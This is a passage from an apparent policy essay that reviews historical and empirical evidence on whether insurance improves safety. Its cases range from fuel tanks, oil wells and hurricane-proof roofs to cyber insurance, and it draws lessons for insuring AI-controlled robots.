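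The mutuals pressed members to install sprinklers once reliable automatic ones appeared in the 1870s and 1880s. An inspector could count the sprinkler heads, test the water supply and see whether stacked cloth blocked the spray. In 1890 competition from the mutuals pushed a group of shareholder-owned insurers to form an association that offered well-protected factories lower rates, a discount they had refused to give Allen.

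The mutuals' members had fewer serious fires than other factories, but this comparison overstates the insurers' effect, because the mutuals admitted only the better mills. Electric lamps were also replacing open flames, and inventors had developed the sprinkler to sell to anyone. Even so, insurance probably led factories to adopt sprinklers sooner, because few insured owners would have bought such an expensive system without a discount.

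Each insurer still had its own rules. In 1895 a sprinkler installer could find nine different standards for pipe sizes and spacing within 100 miles of Boston. Insurers and sprinkler companies met to agree on a single standard, which led to the founding of the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. Fire officials, engineers and others later joined.

Underwriters Laboratories began by testing electrical equipment. Insurers had sent William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to examine the wiring at the 1893 world's fair in Chicago, and he persuaded them to pay for a permanent laboratory. The insurers shared the cost of testing lamps and switches, and the laboratory's label let an inspector who knew nothing about electricity check a product in seconds.

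### Cars

American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. In its best-known crash test, introduced in 1995, a car hits a barrier at 40 mph with 40% of its front, and the institute publishes a grade from good to poor. Most models did badly at first, but within about a decade nearly all new ones earned the top grade. The federal safety agency has published its own frontal crash results since 1979, so Trout is too generous to insurers in repeating a claim that they tested how well cars protect their occupants long before the agency did. But the insurers' test exposed weaknesses that the government's had missed.

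An insurer can learn something about every car of a model from one crash test, but makers may design for the test. In 2012 the institute added a crash in which only the driver's-side quarter of the front hits the barrier. Makers strengthened that side, and in 2016 the institute tried the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good ratings. Only one did well enough for the top grade. A robot maker that knew which kneeling posture a tester would use might similarly be tempted to design for that posture alone.

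Insurers also campaigned for airbags, the subject of a 1994 article by Kneuper and Yandle that Trout cites. In 1981 the federal agency dropped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts. The insurer State Farm challenged the decision, and in 1983 the Supreme Court found that the agency had not justified it. A new rule followed in 1984, and a 1991 law required front airbags in all new cars by the late 1990s. Early airbags opened hard enough to kill nearly 300 people in minor crashes, many of them children, but the federal government estimates that airbags have saved tens of thousands of lives.

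Insurers' lawsuits and lobbying probably brought airbags into ordinary cars sooner, but they can't explain most of the long decline in road deaths. National Safety Council figures reproduced by Langlois and colleagues show that deaths per million vehicle-miles fell by two-thirds, from 0.182 in the mid-1920s to 0.060 in 1957, before the insurers' institute existed. The rate had more than halved again by 1987, when few cars had airbags.

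### Anaesthesia

In the early 1980s American anaesthetists paid some of the highest malpractice premiums in medicine. A patient who stopped getting oxygen could die or suffer brain damage within minutes, and an individual doctor saw too few such accidents to learn much from them.

In the mid-1980s, insurers began letting doctors from the American Society of Anesthesiologists read their files and collect closed claims, meaning cases the insurers had finished handling. About a third of the first 1,500 or so claims involved breathing problems, such as those caused by a tube placed in the esophagus instead of the windpipe. Most of those patients had died or suffered brain damage, and the reviewers thought better monitoring would have prevented most of the injuries.

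Harvard's hospitals had already adopted minimum monitoring rules in 1985, after their shared insurer drew attention to the cost of anaesthesia claims. The society adopted national standards in 1986. Hospitals also bought pulse oximeters, which clip to a finger and measure oxygen in the blood, and some insurers gave discounts to doctors who used them. Over the next two decades, anaesthetists' inflation-adjusted premiums fell. A widely quoted estimate is that deaths caused by anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 operations to one in 200,000, but some hospital reviews using broader definitions find much less improvement.

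The case for crediting insurers rests on their claims files and the pressure of high premiums. But doctors wrote the standards and ran the study, and its main results came out after the national standards were in place. Oximeters, safer drugs and better training would have spread anyway, though perhaps more slowly. Even the oximeter's value is hard to prove, because a trial with more than 20,000 patients found that it helped staff notice low oxygen much more often but did not significantly reduce complications or deaths. The insurers' clearest contribution was their claims files, which held evidence that no single hospital could have gathered.

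### Nuclear reactors

Private insurers would not cover nuclear power plants until the government intervened. To judge the risk of a disaster that had not happened, they then modelled possible causes of an accident and sent specialist engineers to inspect the plants (Trout 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*). American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of private insurers with a monopoly on liability cover for reactors, shares its inspection reports and recommendations with the plants. Part of a plant's premium depends on an engineering rating.

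Insurers' inspections did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut the flow of cooling water until part of the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at an Ohio plant, where operators recovered in time, but the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. An engineer inspecting Three Mile Island's pipes could have missed the most useful warning because it was in another company's records.

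Later in 1979 the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and passes on lessons from one to another. In 1980 they formed what is now Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that covers their own losses from accidents. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO, so a utility that left INPO would also lose its place in NEIL. Trout cites a case from a history of INPO in which a utility ignored INPO's warnings. INPO then shared them with the company's board and the federal regulator, and both the chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs.

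Trout argues that members of a mutual watch one another, and nuclear utilities have strong reasons to do so. If a badly run plant has an accident, the other utilities help pay for it, and the public may turn against all of them. If a shareholder-owned insurer gives detailed advice, rivals may copy it, customers may resent it, or someone may sue over it. But American Nuclear Insurers inspects and advises plants even though it isn't a mutual. Trout attributes this to its lack of competitors and the requirement that plants carry liability cover. A mutual may be the easiest way to get strict inspections, but the nuclear record suggests that other insurers can provide them too.

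It is also hard to separate the effects of NEIL and INPO from those of the government. After Three Mile Island, the federal regulator required better training and redesigned control rooms, and it stationed its own inspectors at the plants. Trout lists the constant threat of regulation as one reason INPO worked. American reactors have since had far fewer unplanned shutdowns, which suggests that operators became more careful. But meltdowns are so rare that the absence of another one in the United States is weak evidence for any single cause.

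### What the successes have in common

In the more convincing cases, an outsider could check the precaution for much less than the losses it prevented. Inspectors could look for corroded boiler plates, for example, or check sprinklers. The insurers also paid for people who understood the equipment, which was expensive. Hartford could spend half its premiums on inspection because boiler owners were buying the inspection as much as the insurance. A restaurant's general insurer would struggle to persuade a customer to pay for such inspections.

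Competing insurers did more when they worked through a joint body. Underwriters Laboratories and the highway institute each produced results that every insurer could use, and the closed claims study drew on files from many insurers. Pooling was most valuable for accidents that no single firm would see often enough to understand. The makers of robot arms hold most of the equivalent records today.

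Insurers also rarely improved safety alone. Boiler laws, fire codes and the airbag rule applied to owners and makers whom insurers could not influence by refusing coverage or rewarding precautions. In several cases, insurers had already tried the precaution or paid for the tests, so lawmakers had a workable measure to adopt.

A robot's guard or emergency stop is about as easy to inspect as a sprinkler. Its learned controller is harder to inspect because dangerous faults can be out of sight, as they were in the overlapping boiler joint at Brockton. A software update can also change the controller overnight, whereas a boiler crack took years to grow. To repeat Hartford's success with robots, an insurer will need a test that can find the controller's faults, or a machine designed so that those faults can't hurt anyone.

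## Does insurance reduce accidents, according to studies with a comparison group?

The best evidence suggests that insurance can reduce accidents when insurers can see whether customers take a precaution and charge them less if they do, or when the law requires firms with few assets to be insured. Where insurers couldn't see how careful their customers were, insurance may have made accidents more common. The studies compare firms, homes or drivers that faced a change in insurance with similar ones that did not. This makes them stronger evidence than the history of boilers and cars, where accident rates were often already falling for other reasons. None of the studies involves robots, so their relevance depends largely on how closely a fuel tank or a roof resembles a machine with a learned controller.

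### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Steel tanks under filling stations rust and leak fuel into drinking water, and one leak costs about $125,000 to clean up. Many stations are small businesses that could not pay for a bad leak. Since the late 1980s, US federal rules have therefore required tank owners to show that they can pay, usually with at least $1 million of cover.

Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide this cover. An owner typically paid $100 per tank a year, and a fuel tax paid for the rest. The fee was the same for a new fibreglass tank as for an old steel one. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to save its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and made owners buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used this difference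 to study what happens when the price of cover starts to depend on risk.

Private insurers set premiums by features they could observe, such as a fuel tank's age and construction. In 2004 Zurich's base premium ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled one more than 35 years old. In 1997 one insurer quoted $1,320 to cover a new three-tank fibreglass system and $5,610 for a bare steel system from 1975, which another insurer refused to cover. A station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year earlier, which would cost the owner about $2,700 on the researchers' assumptions. An owner covered by a state fund would have saved nothing by replacing them early.

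| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks became rarer in all three states, partly because federal rules gave owners until the end of 1998 to replace or upgrade old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that the larger drop amounted to about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years, saving about $400 million in clean-up costs.

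This calculation assumes that Michigan's rate would otherwise have fallen by the same absolute amount as Illinois's. But Michigan started with older tanks and a higher leak rate, so it had more room to improve. A more cautious assumption is that its rate would have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, to about 3.5. The actual rate was 0.9 (about a quarter) lower than that, which equals roughly 2,000 leaks prevented.

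Private insurance could have reduced leaks by making owners more careful or by driving the worst stations out of business. Between 1990 and 2003, the share of sites still operating fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois, so the higher premiums don't seem to have closed more stations overall. But they do seem to have affected which stations closed, because those that shut in Michigan had been more prone to leaks than those that shut in Illinois.

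At sites that stayed open throughout, the leak rate fell from 8.08 to 3.51 in Michigan and from 6.27 to 3.72 in Illinois. Yin and colleagues attribute about half of Michigan's greater improvement to these sites and the other half to sites that closed. Owners who stayed in business also got rid of old equipment. The average number of tanks over 20 years old per site held steady in Michigan but rose by 31% in Illinois.

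Owners with private insurance had a reason to hide leaks, because Zurich charged 10% to 20% more after one. The researchers doubt that many did, because the fine for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day, buyers normally test the soil before buying a station, and state officials check for leaks whenever an owner removes a tank. Illinois's records also lacked an installation date for 53% of its tanks.

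Every station in the comparison had cover of some kind, so the study shows the value of charging by risk but not whether insured stations leak less than uninsured ones, as Trout's net regulatory effect would require. A companion article, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), adds that a regulator can check whether a station has insurance more easily than whether it looks after its tanks. Likewise, a city that licensed delivery robots could ask for proof of insurance even if it had nobody able to inspect the robots.

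### Oil and gas wells in Texas

A company that has finished with an oil or gas well must plug it, or the well may leak methane or pollute groundwater. But a small company can go bankrupt and leave the state with an unplugged well. A 2001 Texas law required all oil and gas producers to post a bond. The usual kind works much like liability insurance. A bonding company promises to pay the state up to a fixed amount if the producer doesn't clean up. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the bond's price depends on the producer's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

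Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the effects of requiring producers to have a bond. The state regulator assigned each producer a month to renew its annual licence, and from March 2002 producers needed a bond when they renewed. Boomhower could therefore compare producers that already had a bond with similar producers that didn't need one for another few months.

Many small firms left the industry. Among the smallest fifth of producers, about 28% left in the year the rule took effect, compared with 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the figure stayed at 7%. The smallest 80% of firms also cut output by about 5% on average when they became subject to the rule, and Boomhower found no such drop at licence renewals in other years. Small firms' most productive leases changed operators about three times as often as usual in the year the rule took effect,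 so good sites did not necessarily close.

The industry did less damage afterwards. The number of wells orphaned each month by producers going out of business fell from about 16 to about three. Orphan wells per lease fell by 65% and violations of water-protection rules by 25%. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas) fell by 69% per active drilling rig. Using Louisiana, which had not changed its rules, as a comparison, Boomhower estimated that blowouts fell by 51%.

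The Texas results are good evidence that compulsory cover made the industry cleaner, and weaker evidence that it made any given producer more careful. Violations fell among small producers but not among large ones, as we would expect if small producers had been taking risks they could not pay for. However, according to the American Economic Association's summary, the small firms with the worst records left the market and production shifted to larger firms. The departures would improve the average record of small firms even if none of the remaining ones had changed its practices. Boomhower also couldn't reliably match blowouts to particular firms.

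Which of these happened matters to a lawmaker, even if someone who lives beside a well may not care, because some of the firms driven out may have been worth keeping. A bonding company has to examine each applicant and charge for it, and that charge can close a small firm that would have been profitable even after paying for all the harm it caused. A compulsory insurance rule for robots could do the same to a careful restaurant with one fryer arm.

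Such a rule protects the public less as costs rise, because the bond is a fixed sum. Texas set it at $250,000 for a firm with 100 wells or more. Plugging a well now typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), so the bond would pay to plug between one and twelve of those 100 wells. Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise*, put the state's bill for orphan wells at a record $202 million, though it might have been higher without the bonds.

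Firms can also shed liabilities by selling the assets that carry them. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman) followed wells in four states and found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to change hands and to go to lower-revenue firms. Five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than idle wells that had kept the same owner, and the gap was larger when the buyer was small. A robot operator could likewise sell ageing machines to a firm with no assets, or put them in a subsidiary. To keep those machines covered, an insurance requirement would have to apply to their next owner too.

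### Drivers who accept a tracking device

Drivers who accept an insurer's tracking device in return for a possible discount tend to have fewer accidents. This could be because the device makes them drive more carefully, or because careful drivers have the most to gain from being monitored and so are more likely to accept it. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, used data from a large US insurer to separate the two explanations.

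A 2019 draft by Jin and Vasserman used records from over a million drivers in 22 states to compare drivers who had a monitoring device in their car with drivers who did not. They needed a sample this large because an average driver makes only about one liability claim in ten years. The device stays in the car only for the first six-month policy period. If it had no effect on driving, the gap in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers would stay the same after it was removed. The gap narrowed, and from this change Jin and Vasserman estimate that drivers were 30% safer while monitored, as measured by insurance claims.

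The change in driving explained 64% of the difference in risk between the two groups during the first six months. Together, these figures imply that for every 100 claims by unmonitored drivers, an equally large monitored group would make about 60. Without the device, the monitored drivers would have made about 86, because safer people had chosen it. An insurer that credited the device with the whole difference would overstate its effect by more than half.

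The benefit also faded when the monitoring stopped. These drivers knew that a good score could earn them a discount, which may have made six months of careful driving worth the effort. They had volunteered, and drivers forced to accept a device might respond less. Few people volunteered, and according to the draft, the average driver disliked being monitored about as much as losing $93.

A robot's logs show what people do around it, such as how often staff override a safety stop or raise the speed limit. If an insurer based its price on those events, managers might pay more attention to them, although the robot's software wouldn't move more cautiously because an insurer was reading its logs. Judging by the driver study, the insurer would probably have to keep monitoring, and it shouldn't assume the first operators to volunteer are typical.

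### Certified roofs in a hurricane

The closest parallel to a discount for a certified robot is in Alabama, which requires insurers to discount the wind premium for homes certified under a construction standard called FORTIFIED. The Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety, a research body that insurers fund, wrote the standard. For the basic certificate, a roof needs stronger nails, firmly fixed edges and a seal that keeps water out if the wind removes the covering. An independent evaluator checks the work, and the owner must renew the certificate every five years.

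In 2025, researchers at the University of Alabama published a comparison of insurance claims from Hurricane Sally, which hit the Alabama coast in September 2020. It covered more than 40,000 homes in the two coastal counties, Mobile and Baldwin. Owners of certified homes filed 55% to 74% fewer claims than owners of ordinary homes, and their claims were 14% to 40% smaller on average. The researchers estimated that if every home had met the standard, insurers would have paid up to 75% less.

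Some of the difference in claims may have other causes. A house that has just earned a certificate usually has a fairly new roof, and its owner may also trim the trees and maintain the windows. But the owners' habits probably don't explain most of the difference, because it is large and engineers had already tested these roof designs in a wind tunnel big enough to hold a house. Sally was a Category 2 storm, so the results may not apply to a much stronger one.

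The study shows that certified homes suffer less damage, but it doesn't measure how many owners improved their roofs because of the discount. Alabama also gives homeowners grants of up to $10,000 for the work, and some coastal towns have similar requirements in their building codes. To measure the discount's effect, a researcher would need to compare owners who received different discounts but had the same access to grants.

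A robot insurer would need both kinds of evidence. It could compare injuries at sites with a certified guard and at similar sites without one, then test whether a larger discount led more operators to fit the guard. Hurricane claims are easier to study because one storm hits thousands of roofs at once, whereas robot injuries happen one at a time at different sites.

### Employers who pay for their own injury record

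Workers' compensation would cover most injuries that robots cause to staff. A large US employer's premium depends heavily on its own past claims (experience rating), while a small employer pays close to the standard rate for its industry. If experience rating reduces injuries, safety should improve most where an injury costs the employer most.

In research published in 1989 and 1990, Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi compared workplace deaths across states and industries with different levels of workers' compensation benefits. More generous benefits, which make each injury more expensive for employers whose premiums reflect their claims, were associated with fewer deaths. Moore and Viscusi estimated that without workers' compensation, the workplace death rate would be as much as a third higher.

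Deaths are a good measure because employers can't easily hide them and workers can't exaggerate them. Many other studies find that workers report more of the less serious injuries when benefits are higher, probably because they have more reason to claim. But the estimate of a third is for a country with no workers' compensation at all, and every state in the data had some. States with generous benefits may also differ in other ways, such as having stricter safety inspections. The result supports the idea that employers respond to the cost of accidents, but I would not rely on the exact figure.

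In 2007, Emile Tompa and colleagues reviewed the research on prevention incentives and found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries, and strong evidence that government citations and fines do. The review suggests that experience-rated premiums are useful, but that employers may respond more to enforcement by safety inspectors.

An employer can also lower its premium without reducing injuries, by contesting claims, pressing injured workers to come back early or discouraging staff from reporting injuries. In a 2002 article based on a survey of Quebec firms, Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon found that experience rating led firms to do more about safety and also to manage claims more aggressively. In a 2009 survey by the US Government Accountability Office, more than a third of occupational health practitioners said they had been asked to give too little treatment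 so that an injury would stay off the company's records.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base robot insurance premiums on injury records. If a restaurant's premium rises whenever its fryer arm burns a cook, the manager may ask the cook not to report the burn. The arm's log might show a contact or a sudden stop at the same moment, and staff would find that harder to suppress than a paper form. The insurer would need direct access to the log, since the maker and the restaurant could both benefit from leaving the event out.

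### Compulsory car insurance and no-fault laws

The clearest evidence that insurance may reduce safety comes from road deaths. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied all 50 US states and Washington, DC, from 1970 to 1998, when many states made car insurance compulsory. They used the timing of these laws to separate the effect of insurance from other differences between states. For every percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers, road deaths rose by about 2%.

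The direction of this effect is easier to believe than its size, which is implausibly large if we take it literally. Suppose that 1% of drivers buy insurance for the first time and that they had been causing 1% of road deaths. For total deaths to rise by 2%, these drivers would have to cause three times as many as before. Uninsured drivers are probably more dangerous than average, so the required change would be smaller, but still very large. Nobody knows exactly how many drivers are uninsured, so researchers also have to estimate that number from insurance claims.

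Cohen and Dehejia also looked at no-fault laws, under which injured people claim from their own insurer and can sue the other driver only in serious cases. In a 2003 version of the paper, they estimated that these laws increased road deaths by about 6%. But in a 2010 review for RAND, an American research institute, James Anderson, Paul Heaton and Stephen Carroll found no convincing evidence that no-fault insurance made accidents more common. States adopted no-fault at about the same time as they were changing speed limits and drink-driving laws, which may be why researchers disagree.

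The dispute is relevant to robots because workers' compensation is also a no-fault system. But weaker liability could affect a restaurant chain owner's behaviour more than a driver's, because a driver still wants to avoid dying in a crash, while the owner may be miles from the robot arm at the fryer.

The American road studies don't necessarily contradict the study of Michigan's fuel tanks. For most of the period that Cohen and Dehejia studied, car insurers knew a customer's age, address and accident record but couldn't monitor their driving. Tank insurers could base their prices on the age and material of each tank. Shavell's model of compulsory cover predicts different results in these two situations.

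### How closely these cases resemble a robot operator

The table ranks the evidence by how closely each setting resembles a business that uses AI-controlled machines. The ranking is a judgment, based mainly on whether the customer is a business and whether the insurer can see if the customer takes the precaution.

| Setting | What changed | Estimated effect | Closeness to a robot operator |
|---|---|---|---|
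| Fuel tanks, Michigan | Private premiums based on risk replaced a flat fee | The yearly leak rate fell by 1.5 more leaks per 100 sites than in Illinois, with about half of the extra fall at sites that stayed open | High. Small firms used equipment that an insurer could inspect, though tanks don't receive software updates. |
| Employers, US | Higher benefits made injuries more expensive | Deaths at work would be up to a third higher without workers' compensation | High for injuries to staff at large firms, low for small firms on standard rates |
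| Certified roofs, Alabama | Owners met a construction standard that earns a discount | 55–74% fewer claims after one hurricane | High for a physical guard or emergency stop, lower for a learned controller |
| Oil and gas, Texas | Every producer had to post a bond | 65% fewer orphan wells per lease and 25% fewer water violations, partly because small firms left | Medium. Many operators also have few assets, but unplugged wells are a different kind of harm. |
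| Monitored drivers, US | Volunteers accepted a tracking device for six months | 30% safer while monitored | Medium. Robots already keep logs, but the study covers individuals who volunteered. |
| Compulsory car insurance, US | More drivers had cover | About 2% more road deaths per percentage point of drivers newly insured | Low if the insurer can inspect the robot and its logs, higher if it can't |
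| No-fault car insurance, US | Injured people could sue less often | About 6% more deaths in one study, no clear effect in RAND's review | Low to medium, mainly through its similarity to workers' compensation |

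## When has insurance failed to make its customers safer?

Insurers have done least to improve safety where checking what customers did was expensive and where hiring good lawyers saved insurers more money than getting customers to take precautions. Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is the best-documented case, and sceptics often cite it against proposals to make AI safer through insurance.

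### What went wrong with cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts to Washington to discuss how the cyber insurance market could grow. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which protections for computer networks worked, then charge less to firms that installed them, as they had done with sprinklers in factories. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that this never happened. The market grew, but insurers mostly helped customers cover the costs of attacks and defend against lawsuits.

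Schwarcz, an insurance law professor, and Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, made the full argument in an August 2025 paper and summarised it that October in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. Cyber insurers began with little data because US firms had to report breaches of personal information but could keep most other attacks secret. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. In 2019 and 2020, insurers failed to foresee a surge in ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment. They then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

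Insurers judged applicants mainly by questionnaire. A firm could truthfully say it used multifactor authentication (a login that needs a second proof, such as a code from a phone) even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Testing a network properly takes experts and time, but brokers and customers pressed for something quicker, and an insurer that insisted on a proper test could lose the sale. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, so a firm that improved its security saved little.

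*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report with co-authors from insurers, brokers and AI companies, is more positive. It says that cyber insurers routinely give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. But a small firm paying $4,000 a year would save at most $1,000, which doesn't buy much security. The report also cites an estimate that insured businesses recover only 28% of their losses in an average breach. Insurers therefore have much less reason to prevent a breach than they would if they covered the whole loss.

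Many cyber policies also reimburse ransoms. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that these payments help hackers finance more attacks, which makes more firms want insurance. Paying a $300,000 ransom to avoid a $1 million shutdown may well be sensible, but the next victim bears part of the cost. It is hard to tell how much insurance adds to the problem, since uninsured firms pay ransoms too. Insurance payouts don't make fryer fires more common, except through arson, so this problem matters for robots mainly if somebody hacks them.

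### Did the required protections work?

After the ransomware losses, insurers became stricter. The broker Marsh lists 12 protections and warns that a firm missing even one risked being refused coverage. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' caution with making multifactor login standard. Insurers probably sped up its adoption, but software companies were also promoting it, and New York's financial regulator already required it of many firms. To measure the insurers' effect, a researcher would have to compare how quickly insured and uninsured firms adopted it.

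The second login step itself works very well. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), by Meyer, Burt and other Microsoft employees, studied Microsoft business accounts with suspicious activity. It estimated that the second step cut the risk of a takeover by 99.2%, and by 98.6% for accounts whose passwords had leaked.

The effect on insurance claims looks much smaller. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched firms' answers to a security questionnaire with claims and incident notices from the year ending in November 2021. It divided the incident rate among firms without each protection by the rate among firms with it, so a ratio above one suggests that the protection helps. Requiring the second step for all remote logins had a ratio of 1.25. Requiring it for administrators' accounts or for sensitive data had ratios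 of about 0.85, which means firms with those rules had slightly more incidents. But requiring it in all three cases had a ratio of 1.44, or about 30% fewer incidents.

Both results can be right, because a company may have thousands of accounts and an attacker needs only one forgotten account or another way in. Similarly, an emergency stop that works in every laboratory test could prevent fewer injuries than expected if a restaurant chain fits it to only half its robot arms.

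Marsh's ratios are correlations based on what firms said about themselves. The highest, 5.58, was for software that keeps security settings in place, but 96% of firms had it, and the other 4% were probably careless in other ways too. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each extra 25% of computers with threat-detection software was associated with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of a breach. This steady pattern is somewhat better evidence, though well-run firms probably install more security tools of every kind.

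Trout and colleagues offer two other arguments that insurers themselves made a difference. One uses loss ratios, the share of premiums that an insurer spends on claims. The gap between the best and worst quarters of the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. They conclude that the more disciplined insurers had fewer and smaller claims. But this comparison sorts insurers by their results. If all 20 had equally risky customers and differed only in luck, the best five would still look much better than the worst five, and a year with more attacks would widen the gap. An insurer can also lower its loss ratio by charging more.

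The other argument comes from a German survey in which insured businesses' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. This is a more useful comparison, but firms that buy cyber insurance may take security more seriously to begin with. There is fairly good evidence that these protections work, but only weak evidence that firms adopted them because of insurance.

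### Reports that insurers never see

Cyber insurers could learn more from their own claims. After a breach, investigators work out how the attackers got in and what would have stopped them. For *Lessons Lost*, Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023) interviewed 69 people, including investigators, insurers and lawyers, and found that insurers seldom learn what the investigators found. One of the largest US cyber insurers saw an investigator's report in fewer than 5% of its claims.

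A company that discovers a breach calls its insurer's hotline, which a law firm typically runs. A lawyer, rather than the company, often then hires the investigators, so that their findings count as part of confidential legal advice and people suing the company can't demand them. To protect that confidentiality, most of the lawyers discouraged formal reports, gave recommendations by phone or in slides, and kept documents away from insurers. One lawyer had reports written in about 75% of cases until a court made Capital One, a US bank, hand over a report on its breach, and now goes without one in at least 75% of cases. An investigator described a long argument over whether a report could state that a server was vulnerable.

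*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) explains why insurers accept not seeing reports on their customers' breaches. A cyber policy also pays for lawsuits after a breach, so a report that helps victims sue would cost the insurer money. Several people told the researchers that insurers also feared losing customers if they asked for the reports. A few insurers have tried to get them anyway. One refused to pay a claim until it saw the report, and another drafted a policy clause requiring customers to hand over all such reports.

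Although the arrangement can make it harder for anyone to prevent the next attack, it can also limit the damage from the current one. Woods and colleagues think insurance has improved planning for attacks, because a small firm with no plan gets a hotline and investigators who have already agreed their fees, often at a discount of about 30%.

### Fewer lawsuits or fewer injuries?

A liability insurer pays for harm only if the victim makes a claim and succeeds. Let p be the yearly probability of an accident, q the probability that the victim then collects, and D the average payment. The insurer expects to pay

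p × q × D

Suppose the chance of an accident is 1% a year, the victim's chance of collecting is 50%, and the damages are $2 million. The insurer's expected payout is then $10,000 a year. A sensor that cut accidents by a fifth would save the insurer $2,000 a year. A legal strategy that cut the victim's chance of collecting from 50% to 40% would save the same amount, but just as many people would get hurt. An insurer that looks only at cost will choose whichever is cheaper.

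Shauhin Talesh, a legal scholar, found this preference in employment practices insurance, which covers employers against claims of discrimination, harassment and wrongful dismissal. For an article published in 2015, Talesh attended industry conferences, interviewed people in the business and read insurers' materials. Insurers and brokers taught employers to see anti-discrimination law mainly as a risk of lawsuits, and offered model handbooks, training and advice on how to document decisions. Some of this may well help employees, but Talesh did not measure whether discrimination became more or less common. US employers can sometimes defeat a harassment claim by showing that they had a complaints procedure which the employee didn't use, so a procedure can be valuable to an insurer even if no employee trusts it. Similarly, the insurer of a robotic fryer arm might value a form on which every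 cook promises to stay clear of the arm, even if the form doesn't prevent injuries.

Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed more than 100 people in the field of directors' and officers' insurance for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010). This insurance pays when, for example, shareholders sue a company's leaders over misleading accounts. They found that insurers assessed a company's management before setting a price but did almost nothing afterwards to monitor or improve it. Executives choose the policy and don't want an insurer second-guessing them. They also buy it with shareholders' money, so a higher premium costs them little personally. The owner of a single restaurant pays the premium, but a manager at a large warehouse company may care about it as little as these executives did.

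Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, accepts that an insurer sometimes gains more by spending on lawyers than on safety. Trout proposes disclosure rules, which make findings harder to hide, and no-fault liability for catastrophes. If the insurer must pay no matter who was at fault, q is close to one and the insurer can save money mainly by preventing harm. Trout notes that US workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after states had introduced workers' compensation. The timing fits, but machinery, unions and safety laws also changed in those years, and employers can still lower q by discouraging injured staff from claiming.

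### Cover sold too cheaply

California stopped setting a minimum price for workers' compensation insurance in 1995. Insurers then competed for customers by cutting prices, often below the likely cost of claims. More than two dozen insurers failed over the following decade. Average premiums rose from less than $2.50 per $100 of wages in the late 1990s to over $6 in 2003.

In 2009, RAND researchers partly blamed the failures on cheap reinsurance (insurance for insurers), which let some insurers sell policies without bearing most of the losses. Injury rates in California kept falling, as they did nationally, so the price war does not seem to have made workplaces more dangerous. But for several years an employer's premium depended more on competition among insurers than on anything the employer did, so it gave the employer little reason to buy a machine guard.

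The same thing happened in cyber insurance, where insurers pass about half of their premiums on to reinsurers. Trout and colleagues argue that competition left underwriters unable to insist on protections before 2020. If reinsurers or regulators had demanded minimum standards then, they write, multifactor login might have spread much earlier and limited the surge in ransomware. This is plausible but impossible to check. Robot insurance is a small, new market in which several insurers may want to establish themselves early, so competition could easily prevent underwriters from insisting on protections there too.

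### Harm that takes decades to appear

Asbestos can cause cancer 20 to 50 years after somebody breathes it in. In a 1918 government bulletin, the insurance statistician Frederick Hoffman reported that American and Canadian life insurers generally refused to cover asbestos workers. Liability insurers kept covering makers of asbestos products for another half-century.

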